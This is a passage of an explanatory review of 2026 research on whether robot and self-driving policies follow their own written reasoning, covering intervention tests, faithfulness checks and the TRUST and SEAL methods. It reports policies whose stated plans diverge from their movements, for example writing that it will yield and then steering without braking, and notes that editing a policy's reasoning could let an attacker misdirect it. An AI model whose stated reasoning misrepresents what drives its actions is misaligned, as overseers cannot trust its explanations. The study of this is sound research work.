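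| Text given to the policy | If the text drives the movement | If the image does |
|---|---|---|
| "A person is in the way. Turn back." | Turns back | Turns back |
| "The corridor is clear. Drive on." | Drives on | Turns back |
| Random words | Unpredictable | Turns back |

A real policy may fall between the two columns. The direction of the change in movement matters as well as its size. If random words disturb the movement as much as a meaningful edit does, the policy is sensitive to its text but doesn't follow it.

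Being able to predict a policy's actions from its written reasoning doesn't show that the reasoning drives them. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) reports a test on 1,181 driving clips in which a reader of the text alone predicted whether the car would stop, and was right for 84.3% of the clips. The car stopped in 24.5% of them, so always predicting "continue" would have been right for 75.5%. The text therefore carried some information about the action, but both could have come from the same camera images.

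The paper therefore also examines the internal states of two policies, Alpamayo for driving and InstructVLA for robot arms. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and some directions of change in that list affect the action more than others. On average, directions associated with the text accounted for only 1.9% of the length of the action-sensitive direction in Alpamayo and 5.3% in InstructVLA. This suggests that most of what determines the car's actions isn't in the text. However, the measurement is geometric, and a small text-related component could still change a decision.

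The benefit of reasoning may even arise entirely in training. *TacitVLA* (2026) compares two policies trained on the same sequences. In one, the part that generates movements reads the reasoning the model has just written. In the other it can't, and the two performed equally well. Learning to write about the scene may have trained the shared network to detect useful features, which would help the robot whether or not any part of the model reads the text later.

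### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the policy chose its action. In their example, a fallen tree blocks a car's lane, and the policy's written reasoning is that the car will move into the clear adjacent lane. If the tree caused the lane change, the car should drive straight on when the tree is removed.

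The first test of whether better driving comes with better reasoning compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving samples. One version was trained only on examples, and the other was trained further by reinforcement learning. For each sample, an annotator judged whether the two versions' written reasoning differed in substance and whether each text fitted the scene. The versions' planned paths were then compared to see which was closer to the human driver's.

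The further-trained version's steering improved most reliably when its text was also better. But it often improved when neither version's text fitted the scene, and sometimes when the older version's text was better. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive. Because nobody edited the text, the comparison can't show that the policy bypassed its reasoning. A network might use a poor text and still drive better because further training improved its steering.

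Their strict definition of faithfulness requires each stage to depend only on the one before it:

p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

Here o is the camera view, z₁ is a description of the scene, z₂ is a justification, z₃ is a decision such as "turn right", and a is the path. If somebody overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right. But a planner that received only the words "turn right" could hardly follow the curve of a particular road. A usable policy will probably always need the camera as well, so the realistic question is how much the text contributes.

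Because such overwriting is impractical during training, Foutter and colleagues check five pairs for consistency instead:

- the camera view and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

A text passes only if all five pairs are consistent. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can pass every check and still choose its path by some means other than its text. They also offer a proof that every strictly faithful policy would pass, but the proof assumes that words keep their ordinary meaning. A car that accelerated whenever it wrote "yield" would fail the check even though its actions depended entirely on its text.

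The first check also does not separate correctness from faithfulness. A car that brakes because it falsely detects a stopped vehicle would fail the check, even though its explanation may correctly state why it braked.

Four people labelled 100 texts to test whether Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could do the checking. It agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of the texts, depending on the pair. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, on Gemini's labels. On 250 held-out examples, its balanced accuracy, which gives consistent and inconsistent pairs equal weight, was 87%. They used Pinocchio's scores as part of the reward when training a driving policy on about 100,000 scenes. The other policies in this table began from the same starting point but received different rewards:

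| What the training rewarded | Path error (lower is better) | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reasoning like the expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Text that predicts the answer | 5.55 | 25.0% |
| Response to swapped text | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Accurate path and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 | 61.4% |

These results come from about 20,000 scenes in Germany, while the training scenes came from the United States. On about 15,000 American scenes, Pinocchio's policy again had the highest pass rate, at 64.8% against 62.4% for the runner-up. In Germany, its path error was about 4% higher than that of the policy rewarded for path accuracy alone (calculated here). The comparison favours Pinocchio somewhat, because Gemini supplied the labels it learned from and also judged the results.

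In the last experiment, Gemini added hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist to 66 German scenes. It then judged whether each text and each path responded properly to the hazard, and whether the two matched. In one scene with a cyclist, a policy trained only for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down, but sped up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without braking.

| Policy | Text responded | Path responded | Both, and they fitted together |
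|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Rewarded for expert-like reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Rewarded for an accurate path | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5. With 66 scenes, that means about five successes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment also changed the image, so the text and the path could each have responded to the cyclist separately. It tests whether the text and the path agree in unusual scenes but can't show that one caused the other.

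### Training on results

Yin and colleagues suspected that a model trained only on examples learns the style of reasoning without using it, so they trained DeepThinkVLA in two stages. The model first imitated annotated demonstrations. It then practised in simulation, where it earned a reward for finishing the task and a small one for formatting its text correctly, but none directly for the text's content.

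They then changed the limits on the simulated arm's joints and measured how far success fell.

| Policy | Fall in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Earlier policy without reasoning (π₀-FAST) | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA, trained on examples only | 32.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA, also trained on results | 24.4 |
| The same, with its reasoning masked | 27.7 |

Reasoning learned from examples gave no protection here, and Yin and colleagues conclude that it becomes functional only after training on results. The last row is the most relevant because masking removes the text at the moment of action. Masking lowered performance by 3.3 points. Training on results had reduced the fall by 7.6 points, so more than half of that improvement remained without the text.

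Their conclusion fits this test better than it fits ordinary conditions. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, Yin and colleagues also trained the same architecture without any reasoning. These are the success rates on its longest tasks:

| | Trained on examples | Also trained on results |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| With reasoning | 94.2% | 96.2% |

Reasoning added 6.4 points before training on results and 6.0 points after, so the benefit predates that training. It may have come from learning to write the text, as the *TacitVLA* comparison suggests. On LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO with changes to cameras, lighting, wording and layout, training on results barely changed the score, from 79.1% to 79.0%.

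### A correct text against a faulty instruction

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, edited DeepThinkVLA's text directly. They used LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks all take place in the same scene, so the images don't show which task the user wants.

The researchers used a program to replace object names, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied it to the text, the instruction or both, and ran 600 episodes of each version.

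| Instruction | Text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Faulty | Policy's own, based on the faulty instruction | 11.5% |
| Faulty | Correct text inserted | 59.3% |

To produce the correct text, the researchers ran the policy separately with the correct instruction and the current image, and discarded its movements. They then gave the text to the policy along with the faulty instruction, so the correct instruction could affect the movements only through the text. Success rose by 47.8 points (95% interval 31.7 to 63.8), with gains on all ten tasks.

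This is good evidence that the text can drive this policy's actions, but the text didn't control them completely. Before the run, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below normal, and it was 38.0 points below. The policy did better with a correct instruction and a wrong text than with a wrong instruction and a correct text, although the researchers did not test that difference statistically because ten tasks were too few.

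The gain could come from inserting the correct text, removing the wrong text, or both. No version of the experiment combined a faulty instruction with no text, so these effects can't be separated. The faulty instructions changed only the objects and kept the verbs, which could still have helped the robot identify the task. Success rose most for turning on the stove, from 3.3% to 90.0%, and this is the only one of the ten tasks in which the robot turns anything on. With the wrong text gone, the words "turn on" might have been enough to lead the robot to the stove. Success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose by only 10 points.

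Wrong reasoning text can also redirect the robot. Trinh and colleagues watched five episodes in which the instruction was to turn on the stove but the reasoning text named something else. In two of them, the text named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot went for it and failed the task. In the other three, the text named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot succeeded.

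When a policy's actions follow its written reasoning, a person can correct the robot by editing that reasoning, and an attacker can misdirect it the same way. Trinh and colleagues cite earlier work by Zawalski and colleagues, where rewriting a policy's reasoning from human feedback raised success on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. They also point out that safety measures that filter or confirm the user's instruction don't check the text the policy writes afterwards.

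### A corrected claim about the grasp

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, obtained a very different result from the same policy. They distinguish whether a program can correct a robot's reasoning from whether the robot then moves as the corrected reasoning would suggest. Their program, TRUST, reads the text as the policy generates it and estimates how likely the finished text is to be correct. If the estimate is low, TRUST increases the probability of words that would raise it, without altering the policy itself.

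After this treatment, an AI judge found far fewer mistakes in the policy's written reasoning. The share of correct claims about whether the gripper held an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct action choices rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. But task success over 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus fell slightly, from 78.9% to 78.3%, as 68 failures became successes and 77 successes became failures.

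In one example, DeepThinkVLA wrote that it was grasping the cream cheese while the gripper was still approaching it. Correcting the text barely changed the movement. The researchers also compared the text with the gripper's movement whenever the policy wrote that it would grasp or release something. Without TRUST, the fingers moved as described in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 mm in 76.1%.

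Some of that 76.1% may be harmless. A robot that writes "Pick up the cream cheese" may spend the next ten steps reaching for it. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) note in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that one sentence of reasoning often has to cover many short groups of movements. Cases where the gripper moved the wrong way are harder to excuse. When the text was about releasing an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

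Karnik and colleagues also replaced the text outright and ran the same 100 episodes with each replacement.

| Text given to DeepThinkVLA | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct text | 89% |
| Claims about the grasp reversed | 87% |
| Object names changed | 87% |
| Claims about position reversed | 88% |
| Choice of action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but effects of up to about 10 points could have gone unnoticed. The edits changed the gripper commands in 19% to 27% of the edited groups of movements, but gibberish changed them about as often as correct text did. No edit detectably changed how close the gripper came to its target.

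TRUST worked better on Alpamayo 1.5. Correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and in the 300 hardest of 888 simulated drives, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. In one scene, the car had planned to drive on because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the text mentioned the yellow arrow for its left turn, the car slowed down to stop.

Karnik and colleagues also counted statements about braking, which rose from 2,701 to 6,066 in the difficult drives, while the total slowdown after them grew from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. It isn't clear whether the slowdown figures are averages per drive or sums over all 300 drives. The car slowed by roughly one metre per second after each statement if they are averages, but only by a negligible few millimetres per second if they are sums. The fall in collisions is therefore stronger evidence than the braking figures.

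### Whether the two DeepThinkVLA results agree

The results are consistent if the text matters more for some kinds of fact than for others. In LIBERO-Goal, only language specifies the user's goal, but the policy's two cameras, one on the wrist and one beside the arm, usually show whether the gripper is holding the cheese.

| | Trinh and colleagues | Karnik and colleagues, using TRUST |
|---|---|---|
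| Instruction | Faulty | Correct |
| What the better text added | The goal | Mainly the state of the grasp and the next action |
| Available from the cameras? | No | Usually |
| Change in success | +47.8 points | −0.6 points |

On this reading, the policy gets the task from the text and the state of the scene from the cameras. Other data from Trinh and colleagues fit this reading. In an earlier round of measurements, replacing object names in the text while leaving the instruction intact lowered the score on LIBERO-Goal by 19.3 points. The drop was 6.2 points on tasks where language only picks out one of two identical bowls, 4.7 on long tasks where the scene largely determines the goal, and 3.2 on tasks where the action is always to put some object in a basket.

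One of Karnik and colleagues' results fits less well. When they too changed object names, again with a correct instruction, success rose by 1 point (interval −5 to +7). In Trinh and colleagues' tests, changing names lowered success by an average of 8.4 points across four groups of tasks (calculated here), which is outside that interval. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different versions of LIBERO and different rules for replacing names. Karnik and colleagues' 100 episodes may also have included few tasks in which the goal was in doubt.

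The distinction between language and camera therefore explains a good deal of the difference, but nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could test it by making both kinds of edit on LIBERO-Goal, first with a correct instruction and then with a faulty one. If the distinction is right, edits about the grasp should have little effect with either instruction, while edits to object names should matter most when the instruction is faulty.

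This would mean that some parts of the text deserve more trust than others. If a delivery robot with such a policy wrote "I am going to room 214 and there is a person ahead", the room number might well have influenced where it went, while the remark about the person could be correct but have had no effect on its movement.

### Checking movements against the plan

Wu, Li and colleagues deal with a different failure, in which the robot's plan is right but its movement is wrong. Their robot might write that it needs to pick up the soup, but then grasp the cream cheese. They call this a lack of faithfulness, but they use the word more broadly than others do. A robot that tries to grasp the soup and drops it also counts as unfaithful in their sense, because it failed to carry out its plan, even though the plan directed the attempt.

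Their method, SEAL, works in three steps after the policy has written the next part of its plan:

1. The policy generates ten different sequences of movements for that part.
2. A separate copy of the simulator runs each sequence and produces images of the result.
3. GPT-4o compares the images with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

The method needs no further training of the policy. Wu and colleagues tested it on LIBERO tasks, with 50 trials per task. The results below are for the policy trained on their largest dataset.

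| Test | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Instruction rephrased | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera position | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |

The gains are large where the policy can do the task but is unreliable. SEAL cannot help if none of the ten sequences works. With the smallest training dataset, success on new combinations was 18% without SEAL and 16% with it.

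Part of the gain may come from the preview rather than the written plan. SEAL previews ten attempts in an exact copy of the world, and any sensible way of choosing among them would probably help. Wu and colleagues compared SEAL with a method that scores short groups of movements without a preview. They did not test the same preview with a judge given only the user's instruction, which would have shown how much the written plan contributed.

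SEAL is also slow. The average computing time per step rises from 147 milliseconds with one sequence to 347 with ten. Each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds. These queries run in the background, but the robot can't start a part of its plan until GPT-4o has accepted a sequence. GPT-4o makes mistakes about partly hidden objects and about whether the gripper is touching an object. To preview the results outside a simulator, the robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them.

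SEAL changes what the text can explain, because once the check is part of the controller, the plan helps determine which movements the robot carries out. The explanation "I moved this way because the result matched my plan to pick up the soup" would then be faithful, but it would not explain why the policy wrote that plan or proposed those ten sequences.

### Few policies, mostly in simulation

Trinh and colleagues, Karnik and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all worked in simulation, where scenes can be repeated exactly without risk to hardware. Foutter and colleagues compared planned paths with recorded ones, so bad plans had no consequences for the cars. Yin and colleagues ran DeepThinkVLA on a physical two-armed robot, which succeeded in 45% of 60 trials. That version had completed only the first stage of training, because trial-and-error training on real hardware would have been unsafe.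 The trials did not test whether the text affected the robot's actions.

Much of the evidence also comes from two families of policies, DeepThinkVLA and Alpamayo, and others behave differently. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA in which the reasoning and the instruction described different tasks. The robot completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction. DeepThinkVLA, by contrast, still succeeded in more than three quarters of episodes when its instruction was right but its written reasoning was wrong.

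To use a robot's written reasoning as an explanation, an engineer would therefore have to repeat the intervention test on that robot, separately for each kind of claim in the reasoning. Even if the policy passed, its reasoning could explain only the policy's part of the controller. If the delivery robot's behaviour tree interrupts the policy at 20% battery, the policy's last text might be "The person is moving aside, so I will drive on", while the robot is already driving to the dock.
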